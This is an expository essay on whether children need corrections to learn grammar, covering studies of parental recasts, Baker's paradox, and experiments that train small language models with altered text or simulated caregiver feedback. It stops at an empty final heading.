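The best-known argument against the idea that children learn grammar from parental feedback is that the feedback is unreliable. In *Negative evidence in language acquisition*, Marcus (1993) calls it "noisy", meaning that parents give the same types of reply to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, but at different frequencies. He calculates that a child would have to repeat a sentence word for word at least 85 times to be reasonably certain that it was ungrammatical.

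The reasoning is easy to reproduce with round numbers. Suppose that parents rephrase 20% of ungrammatical sentences and 12% of grammatical ones. A child says "I eated an apple" and initially thinks it equally likely to be good or bad. If the parent rephrases it, the odds that it is bad rise by a factor of 0.20/0.12, or about 1.67, which takes the probability from 50% to 62.5%. If the parent doesn't, the odds fall by a factor of 0.80/0.88, to a probability of about 48%. After *n* repetitions, *r* of which the parent has rephrased, the odds are

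(0.20/0.12)^r × (0.80/0.88)^(n − r)

If a child says an ungrammatical sentence such as "I eated an apple" 100 times, the parent will rephrase it about 20 times. The odds that the sentence is ungrammatical are then only about 13 to 1. To reach odds of 100 to 1, the child would have to say it about 180 times, with the parent rephrasing it 36 times, and keep count of the replies, which no child will do.

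Marcus's figure of 85 repetitions depends heavily on how often parents respond to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. If parents instead asked a clarification question after 40% of ungrammatical sentences and 10% of grammatical ones, 15 repetitions with six questions would be enough for slightly better odds than 100 to 1. The figure also depends on how certain the child needs to be. At the original rates, odds of 20 to 1 take about 116 repetitions. Even 15 exact repetitions would be a lot, because children, like adults, say most of their sentences only once.

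Pooling changes the result much more, because children do not have to learn about each sentence separately. If a child says "I eated an apple", "I eated it" and "Daddy eated my toast", the replies to all three are evidence about "eated". For some errors this produces plenty of data. Morgan and colleagues counted the nouns that needed an article or a similar word in the recordings of Adam, Eve and Sarah. Eve left out the article 1,215 times in 20 recordings made when she was 18 to 28 months old. That is nearly seven times the 180 replies in the example, and the recordings captured only a fraction of what she said.

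Pooling helps less for verbs like *eat*, because children rarely overgeneralize them. A child who says "eated" 4% of the time would have to use the past tense of *eat* 4,500 times to make 180 errors.

The child also has to know which sentences to pool. "I eated it" is an example of "eated", but also of adding *-ed* to a verb and of putting "it" after one. If the child pooled everything with *-ed*, correction of "eated" could also count against "walked". A child learning articles faces the same difficulty, because "want dog" needs one and "want milk" does not. Pooling can therefore answer the objection that parental feedback is too weak, but only if the child already has roughly the right categories. How children acquire those categories is a large part of what a theory of grammar learning has to explain.

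Marcus also suspected that the whole pattern might be an artefact of how researchers classify replies. If a parent restated in correct English every fifth thing a child said, without noticing whether it was already correct, researchers would record an exact repetition when the child's sentence was correct and a recast when it contained an error. Recasts would then follow only errors, and exact repetitions only correct sentences, even though the parent had paid no attention to the child's grammar.

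This is a good reason not to conclude from such counts that parents notice grammatical errors. The replies can still inform a child, who hears "ate" directly after saying "eated" and does not need to know why. The objection also applies less well to a plain "what?", which counts as a clarification question whatever the child has said. Where the objection does apply, the child still hears correct speech right after making an error, and experiments are needed to test whether this helps.

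### Whether corrections change what children say

Marcus's calculation concerns a child who learns only from how often each type of reply occurs, not from the words of the reply. Saxton (1997), in *The Contrast Theory of Negative Input*, argues that the words matter. In his account, negative evidence occurs when an adult uses a correct form immediately after the child has used an incorrect one in its place. The child notices that the two forms conflict and so has a reason to reject the incorrect one. On this view, one clear contrast might be enough to correct an error, without the 85 repetitions in Marcus's calculation.

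Saxton tested the idea on 36 children with an average age of five. He taught them six made-up verbs with irregular past tenses, so none of the children could have learned the correct forms at home. Each child learned some of the forms through positive input, in which an adult simply used them, and others through negative evidence, in which the adult supplied the correct form after the child made an error. Children reproduced the correct past tense more often after negative evidence and were less likely to persist with the error.

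This is the clearest evidence that the order of events matters. The same children heard correct forms in both conditions, so differences in their ability or in how talkative their parents were could not explain the result. But Saxton measured only immediate effects, and a child may copy what an adult has just said without any lasting change. The children were also about three years older than those who seem to get the most feedback at home.

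To look for lasting effects, Saxton, Phillip Backley and Clare Gallaway (2005) recorded 12 children at about the age of two and again 12 weeks later, and tracked 13 types of grammatical error. For three types, children who received more corrective replies at the first recording had improved more by the second. Correct models that did not follow an error were not associated with improvement. These results partly support contrast theory, but with 13 types of error, one or two associations might arise by chance. The researchers also did not decide which children were corrected, and parents who often correct their children may differ from other parents in many ways.

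The theory also works only if the child assumes that the two forms compete. That assumption is usually right for past tenses, since few English verbs have more than one. It is a poor assumption for word order, where "turned the light on" and "turned on the light" are both fine. This might be one reason corrections helped with some types of error and not others.

Morgan and colleagues had set a stricter test. They argued that earlier studies measured the wrong thing, because a child who starts to use a correct form more often may not have given up the incorrect one. If a child goes from saying "ate" and "eated" five times each to saying them 20 times each, recasts may have taught the child "ate" but have not removed "eated". The proportion of correct uses shows whether the error is going away, so Morgan and colleagues tracked it in Adam, Eve and Sarah for articles and for questions such as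 "What that can do?", over periods of two to 12 weeks. More recasting by adults predicted worse grammar later.

Hardly anybody believes that recasts hold children back, which is what this result would mean if taken at face value. A parent might recast more when a child is struggling, for example, and the child might go on struggling. Bohannon, Padgett and colleagues (1996) replied with simulations in *Useful evidence on negative evidence*. They generated data from artificial learners, fixing in advance whether recasts determined all of the learning, supplemented it, slowed it down or had no effect. The statistical method that Morgan and colleagues had used could not distinguish these cases, so they called the original analyses uninterpretable.

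If they are right, the finding is not evidence for or against recasts. Both sides had hoped to learn from recordings of a few families what only an experiment could show, and no researcher will run an experiment that forbids parents to rephrase their children's sentences for two years. Researchers can, however, train small language models with and without simulated caregiver feedback and compare the results, though this tests only models, not children.

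Some children seem to resist correction altogether. The psychologist Martin Braine spent several weeks trying to persuade his young daughter to say "other spoon" instead of "other one spoon". She could repeat "other" and "spoon" after him, but then asked again for the "other one spoon". Anecdotes like this show that a child may not respond to a correction immediately, but we can't tell from them whether the correction had any effect a month later. They also come from parents who insisted on a rule, which parents don't do in most recasts.

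### Whether children need corrections

Marcus argues that children don't need feedback to learn grammar, mainly because they receive it so unevenly. No type of feedback reaches all children at all ages for all types of error, yet children generally stop overgeneralizing. Sarah did not hear more expansions or clarification questions after her errors, and corrective replies to Adam and Eve declined before their errors did. If a particular kind of reply were necessary, children who went without it would never stop making errors like "eated".

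The weakness of this argument is that it considers each type of reply separately. A child who hears few recasts may hear more clarification questions, and corrections heard at age two might still have an effect at four. The studies also covered few children and sampled a small part of their conversations. So they show that no single kind of reply is likely to be essential, but not that children could do without all of them.

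Marcus concludes that children must have internal mechanisms for unlearning errors. This is true in a broad sense, because even a child who gets perfect corrections needs some way to act on them, but the mechanisms need not be specific to grammar. Marcus's own explanation is that memories of "ate" come to block the *-ed* rule, and that this works better the more often a child has heard "ate". This requires a lot of positive evidence and a preference for one past tense per verb, but no correction.

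Corrections would not fully explain how children learn grammar, even if every child received them. Morgan and colleagues argue that corrections could replace only some of the innate constraints that linguists have proposed. A parent can respond only to errors that a child makes. If children never try some of the wrong grammars that would fit what they have heard, something other than correction must explain why.

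In *Early Language Experience in a Tseltal Mayan Village*, Marisa Casillas, Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson (2020) made day-long recordings of ten children under about three in a community in southern Mexico where adults seldom speak to young children. Others spoke directly to these children for an average of only 3.6 minutes an hour, yet the children began to babble, say words and combine words at about the usual ages. Early language learning therefore probably does not require the long one-to-one conversations of the American recordings.

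The Tseltal findings are weaker evidence about negative evidence in particular. Learning to combine two words is very different from learning to stop saying "eated" or its Tseltal equivalent, and Casillas and colleagues measured how much speech the children heard, not how people responded to their errors. A few minutes of conversation an hour could still include some corrections. These children also get some kind of signal, since Nikolaus and colleagues note that people ask for clarification in a wide range of cultures.

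The most direct evidence comes from a boy who had been unable to speak from birth, for unknown neurological reasons, and so could not make errors for anyone to correct. In a textbook chapter, Pinker reports that the linguist Karin Stromswold tested the boy and found that he understood complicated sentences and accurately judged whether sentences were grammatical.

We cannot infer from one boy how most children learn, and he may have heard people correct other children. But he learned to reject ungrammatical sentences, the ability Dentella and colleagues tested in adults and chatbots, without any recasts of his own sentences. Their claim that no child gets usable negative evidence is too strong, given how the children in Saxton's study learned past tenses. The weaker claim that people can learn to reject ungrammatical sentences without feedback on their own speech has good support and is enough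 for the comparison with models. The boy could still use the sentences he heard, the absence of others he might have expected, and whatever inborn knowledge of grammar children have. We cannot tell from his case how much each contributed.

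## How models trained on text alone learn what speakers do not say

A base model gets no corrections, so researchers can use it to study how much a learner picks up without them. They can also delete chosen sentences from the training text, train a fresh model on the rest and compare it with one trained on the full text. In 2026 several groups used this method to find out how a learner comes to avoid sentences like "Mom laughed the baby" when nobody has rejected them.

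### Baker's paradox

English speakers can say "She gave the books to the library" or "She gave the library the books". *Donate* means nearly the same as *give*, but "She donated the library the books" sounds wrong. *Break* and *laugh* differ in a similar way. Speakers can say "The cup broke" and "The baby laughed". To add who caused the event, they can say "Tom broke the cup", but they say "Mom made the baby laugh" rather than "Mom laughed the baby".

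A learner has to extend such patterns to some new verbs. But one who extended them to every verb would say "Mom laughed the baby" and, as with "eated", would never hear a correct sentence that ruled it out. C. L. Baker described this problem in 1979, and linguists now call it Baker's paradox. Children do make such errors. *Testing a computational model of causative overgeneralizations* (Ambridge, Doherty and colleagues, 2022) lists those of one English-speaking child, who said "Don't swim me" at two and a half, "I'm dancing it" a month later and, at four, that mermaids "can die baddies".

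Leong and Linzen (2026), in *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning*, compare two passive sentences, "One hour was lasted by the meeting" and "The editor was defenestrated by the writer". Most people have probably never heard either verb in the passive, because *last* doesn't allow it and *defenestrate* (to throw out of a window) is so rare. Yet English speakers reject the first sentence and accept the second. They cannot have been born knowing which verbs to exclude, since languages differ. In Kinyarwanda, a language of Rwanda, the equivalent of "Two buttons are had by the shirt" is grammatical. So a learner has to work out from the particular language which unheard forms are ungrammatical and which are only rare.

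### Preemption, entrenchment and meaning

One proposal is *preemption*: a learner avoids a form because speakers use a competing form with the same meaning instead. Whenever somebody causes a baby to laugh, people say "She made the baby laugh", although "She laughed the baby" would have been shorter. Ambridge and Blything (2024), in *Large language models are better than theoretical linguists at theoretical linguistics*, explain a formula for this by the linguist Adele Goldberg. For *laugh*, the strength of preemption is the probability

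P("X made Y laugh" | a situation in which "X laughed Y" would fit equally well)

Nobody can count such situations directly, so as a rough substitute, researchers calculate what share of a verb's uses in the two patterns has *make*.

The other main proposal is *entrenchment*, in which a learner avoids a new use of a verb because the verb is so common in other uses. On this account, "He laughed" and "She laughed at me" are as much evidence against "She laughed the baby" as "She made the baby laugh" is. The learner infers that a verb heard so often would already have appeared in this pattern if the pattern were allowed.

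Preemption and entrenchment are hard to tell apart because every sentence that contributes to preemption also contributes to entrenchment. In *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) counted uses of *laugh* in 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. They found 1,781 uses as a verb, including 99 in sentences like "make her laugh". Preemption relies on only those 99, while entrenchment relies on all 1,781. Verbs that are common overall also tend to be common after *make*. For this reason, *The crosslinguistic acquisition of sentence structure*, a 2020 study of five languages, could not separate the two effects. Ambridge, Doherty and colleagues report that the correlation between its two measures ranged from 0.75 to 0.96, depending on the language.

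Unsurprisingly, then, studies of people disagree. In *Preemption versus Entrenchment* (2015), children and adults rated errors such as "Daddy giggled the baby". Nine- and ten-year-olds and adults rated an error lower if its verb was common overall, but a verb's frequency in the closest competing pattern did not predict the ratings. *Learners restrict their linguistic generalizations using preemption but not entrenchment* (2025) reports the reverse, from experiments in which adults and children learned artificial languages. In *Effects of Both Preemption and Entrenchment in the Retreat from Verb Overgeneralization* (2018), Ambridge, Barak and colleagues reanalysed earlier data and found evidence for both. Artificial languages let researchers control exactly what people hear, but as Leong and Linzen point out, they often have fewer than 50 words, and people may not learn them the way they learned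 their first language.

Learners could also use verb meaning to work out what speakers do not say. Laughter comes from inside the person who laughs, whereas a cup usually breaks because of something outside it. A learner who noticed that "Tom broke the cup" describes direct, physical causation might avoid "Mom laughed the baby" without counting how often each verb appears in such sentences.

### Verbs that resist the passive

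Leong and Linzen first asked 84 English speakers in the United States to rate active and passive sentences on a scale from 0 to 100, and kept the 60 whose answers to clear cases made sense. The sentences used 28 verbs, 18 of which linguists had described as resisting the passive. They called the rating of an active sentence minus that of its passive the "passive drop". It averaged 61.9 points for *last*, *take* and *require* in sentences about duration, and 8.9 points for ordinary action verbs such as *push*. Linguists had also listed *emit*, *discharge* and similar verbs as exceptions, but their average drop was 8.4 points, so ordinary speakers evidently don't share all the judgments in the linguistics literature.

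The researchers then trained five small models with the GPT-2 architecture on 100 million words of web text, about as much language as an English speaker encounters by adolescence. They measured the models' passive drop for each pair of sentences by subtracting the passive's log-probability from the active's. Averaged by verb, the models' passive drops correlated with people's at 0.91. For individual sentence pairs, the correlation was 0.65, well below the 0.93 that the consistency of the human ratings allowed. A much simpler model that predicts each word from the previous two reached 0.68 by verb, so the rarity of strings like "was lasted by" explains only part of the result.

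The models did worse on an older set of ratings for 475 verbs, where the correlation by verb was 0.42. Those ratings were less consistent, which limits how well any model could match them, but the models also fell further short of that limit. Leong and Linzen acknowledge that all the verbs in their own set that passivise easily are fairly common, so their passives probably appeared many times in the training text. The set had no verbs like *defenestrate*, which make the paradox hard because they are rare but still passivise easily.

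To find out what the models had relied on, Leong and Linzen changed the training text. Originally, *drop* occurred in the active about three times for every passive, and *last* about 181 times. They deleted all but 18 of the 1,146 passives of *drop*, and a few of its actives, so that its ratio matched that of *last*. They then trained new models. They did this for twelve pairs of verbs, and each time the passive drop of the altered verb grew by 2 to 4 points on the log-probability scale. Other verbs did not change reliably. But in eleven of the twelve pairs, the altered verb still took the passive more easily than the verb whose ratio it now matched, so the models must use something besides the ratio.

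This experiment mostly removed positive evidence. Training on 18 passives of *drop* instead of 1,146 gives a model less evidence that the verb can be passive, whether or not the model also treats the actives as evidence against it. Leong and Linzen later tested entrenchment more directly by inserting an invented verb into the training text up to 2,000 times, always in the active. The more often the verb appeared, the larger its passive drop became, even though the number of passives stayed at zero.

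They also tested the role of meaning. In a typical passive, something happens to the subject, as when a cup is dropped by a boy, but a meeting that lasts an hour does nothing to the hour. They replaced verbs like *drop* in active sentences with *last*, *cost* and *resemble*, so that, for example, a pilot "lasted" a bomb into the water. The passive drop shrank for *cost* and *resemble*, as the theory predicts, but not for *last*. This may be because most uses of *last* have no object, and the researchers did not change those.

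The invented verb's passive drop was slightly larger when the verb described actions that affect something, such as robbing a shop, than when it described relations, such as bordering a park. Leong and Linzen count this as support for the theory, but the theory predicts the opposite. The difference was barely significant, and the two conditions used different test sentences, so it is weak evidence either way. Their evidence for an effect of frequency is much stronger than their evidence for an effect of meaning.

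### A case for preemption

In *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tried to separate preemption from entrenchment, which Leong and Linzen had not. They tested 14 base models, with 124 million to 70 billion parameters, on 120 pairings of a verb with a sentence pattern. Eighty pairings used verbs of the *give* and *donate* type, 20 used causatives like *laugh*, and 20 used verbs like *pour* and *fill*, which take different objects (one pours water into a cup but fills a cup with water). For each verb, they subtracted the average surprisal per word of the usual pattern from that of the less usual one. A large difference means the model strongly favours the usual pattern.

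In LLaMA-2 7B, a model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, the difference averaged 2.41 bits per word for *give*-type verbs that nearly always take one pattern, and 0.33 bits for verbs that take both about equally. Across the 80 verbs, the difference correlated at 0.79 with the choices people had made between the two patterns. Larger models matched people better, even when trained on the same text. In one family of such models, the correlation rose from 0.52 at 160 million parameters to 0.78 at 12 billion, so a larger network can learn more from the same evidence.

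Guo and colleagues then asked whether competition or sheer frequency explained the differences. They chose 20 verbs with a clear competing pattern and 20 without one, equally common overall. The difference in LLaMA-2 7B was 2.36 bits for verbs with a competitor and 0.91 for the others. They also gave each verb a preemption score,

(uses in the usual pattern + 1) / (uses in both patterns + 2)

and this predicted the models' differences much better than the verb's total frequency did. The partial correlations, each of which holds the other measure constant, were 0.72 and 0.24. For people's choices they were 0.58 and 0.12.

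A problem with this score is that it also measures positive evidence. A verb that occurs 98 times in the usual pattern and never in the other scores 0.99, while a verb that occurs 49 times in each scores 0.50. The two verbs are equally common, so entrenchment should affect them equally. But a model has seen the less usual pattern 49 times with the second verb and never with the first. That alone could lead it to give the pattern a higher probability with the second verb, without any competition. The classification of verbs is also debatable. Guo and colleagues class *swim* as having no close competitor for saying that somebody causes the swimming, though "made him swim" seems as available as "made him laugh".

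To show cause and effect, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on 5,000 sentences that changed how often ten *give*-type verbs appeared in each pattern. Tripling the usual pattern raised the difference between the patterns by 0.73 bits, while tripling the less usual one lowered it by only 0.29. They interpret this asymmetry as a sign that established forms actively block competing ones, but acknowledge that it might instead arise because the usual pattern already dominated the original training text. They also note that fine-tuning a trained model doesn't recreate how it first acquired its preferences, and that changing the training text from the start is a stronger test.

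### Taking away the competing sentences

Wang and colleagues ran that stronger test. They trained 115-million-parameter models, again with the GPT-2 design, on the 26 million words of child–caregiver conversation, which is less than most teenagers have heard. They stripped endings from all words, so that *laugh* and *laughed* counted as the same item, and focused on *go*, *laugh*, *cry*, *sleep*, *sneeze* and *smile*. Models trained on the full text scored "Tommy laugh Mary" as more surprising than "Tommy make Mary laugh", and showed the same pattern for the other five verbs. The preference generally ran the other way for verbs like *hit*, so the models had learned a restriction on particular verbs rather than a general preference for *make*.

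The researchers then made two versions of the text for each verb. For *laugh*, one version lacked the 99 sentences like "make her laugh", and the other lacked 99 other uses, such as "He laughed". *Laugh* was equally frequent in both, so entrenchment predicts no difference between models trained on them. If preemption matters, models trained without the "make her laugh" sentences should give "Tommy laugh Mary" a higher probability, because they have not learned the competing phrasing that would block it.

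For most of the six verbs, the models gave sentences like "Tommy laugh Mary" a lower, not higher, probability without the *make* sentences. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had learned from verbs like *boil* that the two patterns go together, since people say both "She boiled the water" and "She got the water to boil". "She made him laugh" would then be evidence for "She laughed him", not against it.

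Training that makes one continuation more likely must make others less likely, but this doesn't determine which others. Each adjustment also changes weights that the model uses for many sentences, so one that ties *laugh* more closely to someone who causes the laughter may also make "Tommy laugh Mary" more likely.

The researchers also measured surprisal just before and after each training step that included a sentence like "make her laugh". The two patterns tended to become more or less surprising together, whereas under preemption they should move in opposite directions. This evidence is weaker than it looks because each step covered about 8,000 words, and the surprisal of two test sentences about Tommy, Mary and laughing might well rise or fall together whatever those words were.

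Wang and colleagues did find a weak preemption effect when they removed the *make* pattern and its relatives (*let*, *get* and so on) for all verbs, a total of 7,452 sentences. The resulting models assigned a slightly higher probability to "Tommy laugh Mary" than models trained without the same number of other sentences. Perhaps "make him cry" and "make her giggle" together make "laugh her" less likely, even if "make her laugh" alone does not. The positive-evidence account does not obviously explain this, since on that account removing every *make* sentence should have made "Tommy laugh Mary" even less likely.

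Some of these results are based on few examples, with *smile* occurring after *make* and similar verbs only 15 times in the whole text. When the researchers repeated the experiment without stripping the endings, the results for *smile* and *sneeze* switched to the direction that preemption predicts. They also assumed that the shorter pattern would have fitted in every *make* sentence, which may not be true. The models had no information about what was happening when someone spoke.

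A model that has such information behaves more like a child. Ambridge, Doherty and colleagues describe a very simple network that receives a verb together with people's ratings of its meaning, such as how far the cause and its effect merge into a single event. It learns to predict which pattern speakers use. At first it favours "Someone laughed the boy". After about twelve rounds of 10,000 utterances its preference starts to reverse, and it settles at roughly 70% for "made the boy laugh" and 30% for the error. It does this without corrections or labels, but the researchers chose which aspects of meaning it would receive, whereas a child has to discover them.

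### How a difference can look like preemption

Guo and colleagues found strong preemption and Wang and colleagues found almost none, partly because they measured different things. Guo and colleagues subtracted the surprisal of the usual sentence from that of the unusual one. Wang and colleagues looked only at the unusual sentence, and they argue that the subtraction can make preemption appear where there is none.

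Suppose one model learns from text that includes "make her laugh" and another learns from text without it. The surprisals below, in bits per word, are invented, but they follow the pattern that Wang and colleagues found for *laugh*.

| Training text | "Tommy laugh Mary" | "Tommy make Mary laugh" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "make her laugh" | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Without it | 6.2 | 4.0 | 2.2 |

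The difference in surprisal between the error and the correct sentence is larger for the model trained on "make her laugh", but only because that training made the correct sentence much easier to predict. The error also has a slightly lower surprisal in that model, at 6.0 bits against 6.2. A larger difference can therefore make it seem that the training sentences blocked the error, even when the error has become easier to predict. When Wang and colleagues recalculated their results as differences, *laugh*, *go* and *sneeze* all appeared to show preemption.

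This is a serious problem for the fine-tuning experiment. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-2 on more sentences in the usual pattern and found that the gap between the patterns widened, but it would have widened even if nothing had happened to the unusual pattern. Their correlation with human choices is less affected, because people were also choosing between two sentences. The gap is a sensible measure of which sentence a speaker would pick, though it cannot show why the other is unlikely.

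The objection also applies to Leong and Linzen's invented verb. Its passive drop grew with exposure, but sentences containing the verb also became more probable. The active apparently gained more than the passive, so the drop grew without the passive becoming less likely. Part of the rise in probability occurred simply because the models had seen the new word more often. Ambridge and Blything defend differences as the cleanest measure for this reason, since they cancel out the low probability that models give rare words in general. Wang and colleagues did not need that correction because *laugh* was equally common in both of their texts.

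I find the experiment by Wang and colleagues more convincing on whether "make her laugh" teaches a model to avoid "laugh her", but it does not rule out preemption elsewhere. They studied one kind of error in small models. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned models on verbs like *donate*, and Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that found a form of preemption for such verbs.

### Questions, islands and the amount of text

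Besides restrictions on single verbs, a speaker has to learn general rules. Linguists have argued that evidence for some of these rules is so rare in what people say that no child could learn them from it. This argument is called the *poverty of the stimulus*. Yang and colleagues built a test called POSH-Bench around four such cases. In one, a learner must turn a statement with two auxiliary verbs into a question, producing "Will the man who did read the book leave?" rather than "Did the man who read the book will leave?". Another concerns *islands*, parts of a sentence from which a question word cannot move. English allows "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" but not "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?". The other two concern words like *herself* and the contraction *wanna*, which is fine in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?".

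They trained models on mostly transcribed speech, using 10, 30 and 50 million words to cover the range of estimates for a child's first five years. They removed the sentences that display the target rules most directly, so the models had neither labelled errors nor clear positive examples. The table gives the percentage of sentence pairs in which models with the GPT-2 design gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Guessing would give 50%.

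| Construction | 10 million words | 30 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2 | 72.0 | 72.2 |
| Questions | 55.7 | 54.7 | 53.8 |
| *Herself* and *himself* | 52.8 | 57.6 | 65.1 |
| *Wanna* | 77.7 | 70.1 | 84.9 |

The result for islands is fairly good evidence that a model can learn something about a general restriction without labels. The result for questions is less convincing because, although it is statistically above chance, it doesn't improve with more text, and a model that uses only the previous four words did slightly better at all three sizes. On questions, the larger models may be relying on familiar word sequences rather than sentence structure. Putting the direct examples back made no consistent difference.

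Children improve faster. In experiments that Yang and colleagues cite, 38% of questions were correct among children aged about three to four and a half, compared with 80% among older children up to nearly six. On one type of island, accuracy rose from 55% to 92.5% within about a year. The children had to produce questions or respond to them, so their scores are not directly comparable with the models', but the difference in pace is large. The published GPT-2, which learned from about 8 billion words, reached 95.1% on islands and 78.7% on questions. More text was enough to bring large gains without labels, but it took more words than any child could hear.

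### How far a learner gets without labels

On some versions of the argument about negative evidence, no learner could acquire these restrictions from positive evidence without inborn knowledge of grammar. A single counterexample refutes such a claim. Leong and Linzen's models start with no list of verbs that resist the passive, and their training never marks "was lasted by" as wrong, yet they give it a suitably low probability. They are a counterexample whether they do this by preemption, by entrenchment or in some other way. Direct negative evidence is therefore not necessary for learning at least some restrictions, if learning means making the bad sentence less likely than the good one.

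However, the models of Wang and colleagues presumably trained on some corrections, because conversations between children and caregivers include recasts. These seem unlikely to explain the results, but nobody has removed them from the training text to check.

A harder limit concerns new and rare words. To solve Baker's paradox, a learner must reject *last* in the passive but accept *defenestrate*, and these studies mostly tested rejection. Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, inserted invented words into 16 million words of Wikipedia and tested whether a small model could use them correctly in new sentences. For some constructions, it failed even after training on up to 100 sentences that used the word in the same structure, if the other words were different. Such a learner might avoid many errors only because it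 extends patterns too little, whereas a child who says "Don't swim me" extends them too far.

These experiments also measure probabilities, not grammaticality judgments. Ambridge and Blything asked text-davinci-002 for judgments. It was one of the three models that failed to beat chance on ungrammatical sentences in the 2023 test by Dentella and colleagues. After practice with a five-point scale, it rated sentences such as "Someone laughed the man" and "Someone made the man laugh". Its preferences between the two patterns correlated with those of adults at 0.92. Its ratings of the shorter pattern alone correlated at 0.90, so the agreement did not come from subtracting one rating from the other. The model had been fine-tuned, and each question showed it both sentences, which made them easy to compare. Even so, it had learned something about which sentences English speakers avoid, despite its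 poor answers in the 2023 test.

These studies show that a learner can learn some grammar without direct negative evidence. They don't show how much more or how much faster it would learn with such evidence, because none of them trained a second model on the same text with corrections added.

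## Small language models trained on simulated caregiver feedback

Researchers can run an experiment on language models that would be unethical to run on children. They train a model on caregivers' speech, copy it, and give only the copy feedback on the sentences it produces. They can also test one kind of feedback at a time, whereas parents give a child several at once. In the studies that have done this, some kinds of feedback made a model's own sentences more grammatical, but none of the realistic kinds reliably improved its preference for grammatical sentences over ungrammatical ones.

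### How a caregiver's reply becomes a reward

Nikolaus and Fourtassi (2026), in *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations*, used the method for one kind of feedback, and Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, extended it to four. It works like this:

1. Train a small model to predict the next word in caregivers' speech to children, leaving out what the children said. The speech comes from CHILDES, a public archive of transcribed conversations.
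2. Score each caregiver's reply in the archive, for example by whether it is a clarification request.
3. Train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict that score from the child's utterance alone.
4. Let the small model produce utterances, score them with the reward model, and adjust the small model so that high-scoring utterances become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Repeat this up to several thousand times.

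RLHF follows much the same procedure, except that its reward model learns from people's ratings of a chatbot's answers.

Suppose that caregivers ask a clarification question after 40% of utterances like "me want dog" and after 10% of utterances like "I want a dog". A reward model trained to predict these questions will score the first kind lower, so training the small model on those scores will make "me want dog" less likely and "I want a dog" more likely. Liu and colleagues also penalised the small model for moving too far from its original probabilities, because it might otherwise produce only a handful of high-scoring sentences. Utterances with fewer than three words and punctuation marks in total got a score of −1, so the model could not avoid questions by producing very short utterances.

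The small model receives only a number, never the caregiver's words. These experiments therefore do not test Saxton's contrast theory, in which a child learns from hearing "ate" straight after saying "eated". They are closer to the case Marcus analysed, where the learner can use only the frequency of different replies.

But the model has a much easier task than Marcus's child, who has to keep count of inconsistent replies. The reward model has already averaged over many conversations, so it gives utterances like "me want dog" a low score every time. It also groups utterances that belong together, which is the hard part of pooling replies. Liu and colleagues built their reward models from a Microsoft language model already trained on ordinary text, so the reward models may have grouped utterances using knowledge of grammar that no two-year-old has.

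The models could also get a generous amount of feedback. Over up to 6,000 rounds of 1,024 utterances, a model could get scores for about six million utterances, roughly 17 times the number of exchanges in the 2022 study of 326 children and their caregivers. An improvement under these conditions shows that caregivers' replies contain useful information about grammar, but it doesn't show that a child could extract it.

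### Clarification requests

In *Learning Grammar from Caregiver Feedback*, a talk about this research, Fourtassi gives the example of a child who says "Need some milk", hears "Hm?" and tries again with "I need some milk". The question does not identify the missing word, but it may lead the child to give up the first version. Such requests for clarification are a plausible source of negative evidence because caregivers make them more often after ungrammatical utterances, as Nikolaus, Prévot and Fourtassi (2023) found in *Communicative Feedback in Response to Children's Grammatical Errors*.

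Nikolaus and Fourtassi trained a reward model to predict these requests, then rewarded a small language model for utterances that were unlikely to prompt one. Afterwards the language model produced more grammatical utterances than a model trained only on caregivers' speech. Because both had started from the same training, the difference came from the feedback.

The researchers also tested the models on two large sets of minimal pairs, BLiMP and Zorro. A typical pair is "The dogs in the park are jumping" and "The dog in the park are jumping". Zorro uses only words found in CHILDES, so that a model trained on speech to children does not fail just because the words were missing from its training data. The feedback did not improve scores on either set.

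### Four kinds of feedback compared

Liu and colleagues asked whether other replies might work better. They trained small models with the GPT-2 design on 100,000, one million and 10 million words of caregivers' speech. At Dąbrowska's estimate of 28,800 words a day, these amounts correspond to about three and a half days, five weeks and just under a year of listening. The researchers then fine-tuned the models with rewards based on four kinds of feedback:

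- *Communicative feedback* consists of clarification requests ("huh?"), which count against an utterance, and acknowledgments ("okay"), which count in its favour.
- *Structural alignment* measures how far the caregiver reuses the grammatical pattern of the child's utterance.
- *Semantic contingency* measures how close the reply is in meaning to what the child said.
- *Affective feedback* measures how warm or approving the reply is.

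They also built an idealized reward that targeted grammatical errors directly, to find out how much this kind of training could achieve in principle.

For each reward and each amount of text, they repeated the training with three random starting points for the original model and three for the fine-tuning. They then sampled up to 10,000 utterances at a time and estimated how much each reward changed the probability that an utterance was grammatical. The table gives these estimated changes in percentage points, relative to the models that received no feedback.

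| Feedback | 1 million words | 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Structural alignment | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Clarification requests | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Acknowledgments | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| Affective feedback | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Semantic contingency | −9.2 | −6.1 |

All these changes were statistically significant except those for acknowledgments. The smallest models, trained on 100,000 words, produced so many non-words that their results were unreliable.

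Extra training alone cannot explain the gains, because the same procedure made utterances less grammatical when the reward was based on warmth or similarity of meaning. Shorter sentences, which leave less room for mistakes, cannot explain them either, because the estimates control for length. However, most of the effects, good and bad, were smaller in the models trained on more text. Two amounts of text are too few to establish a trend, but the results give no reason to expect larger gains in a learner that has heard as much as a four-year-old.

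The results also depend on a program that classified utterances as grammatical or not. Nikolaus, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Annotation of Grammaticality in Child-Caregiver Conversations*, developed it from more than 4,000 utterances that people had labelled, and it agreed with the labels nearly as well as people agreed with one another. It still misclassified some of the models' output, rejecting the grammatical command "come down the street" and accepting "yes a banana puppy". Liu and colleagues found broadly the same pattern with a second measure based on an automatic grammar corrector, so these mistakes probably do not account for the main differences.

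### Why a repetition can carry negative evidence

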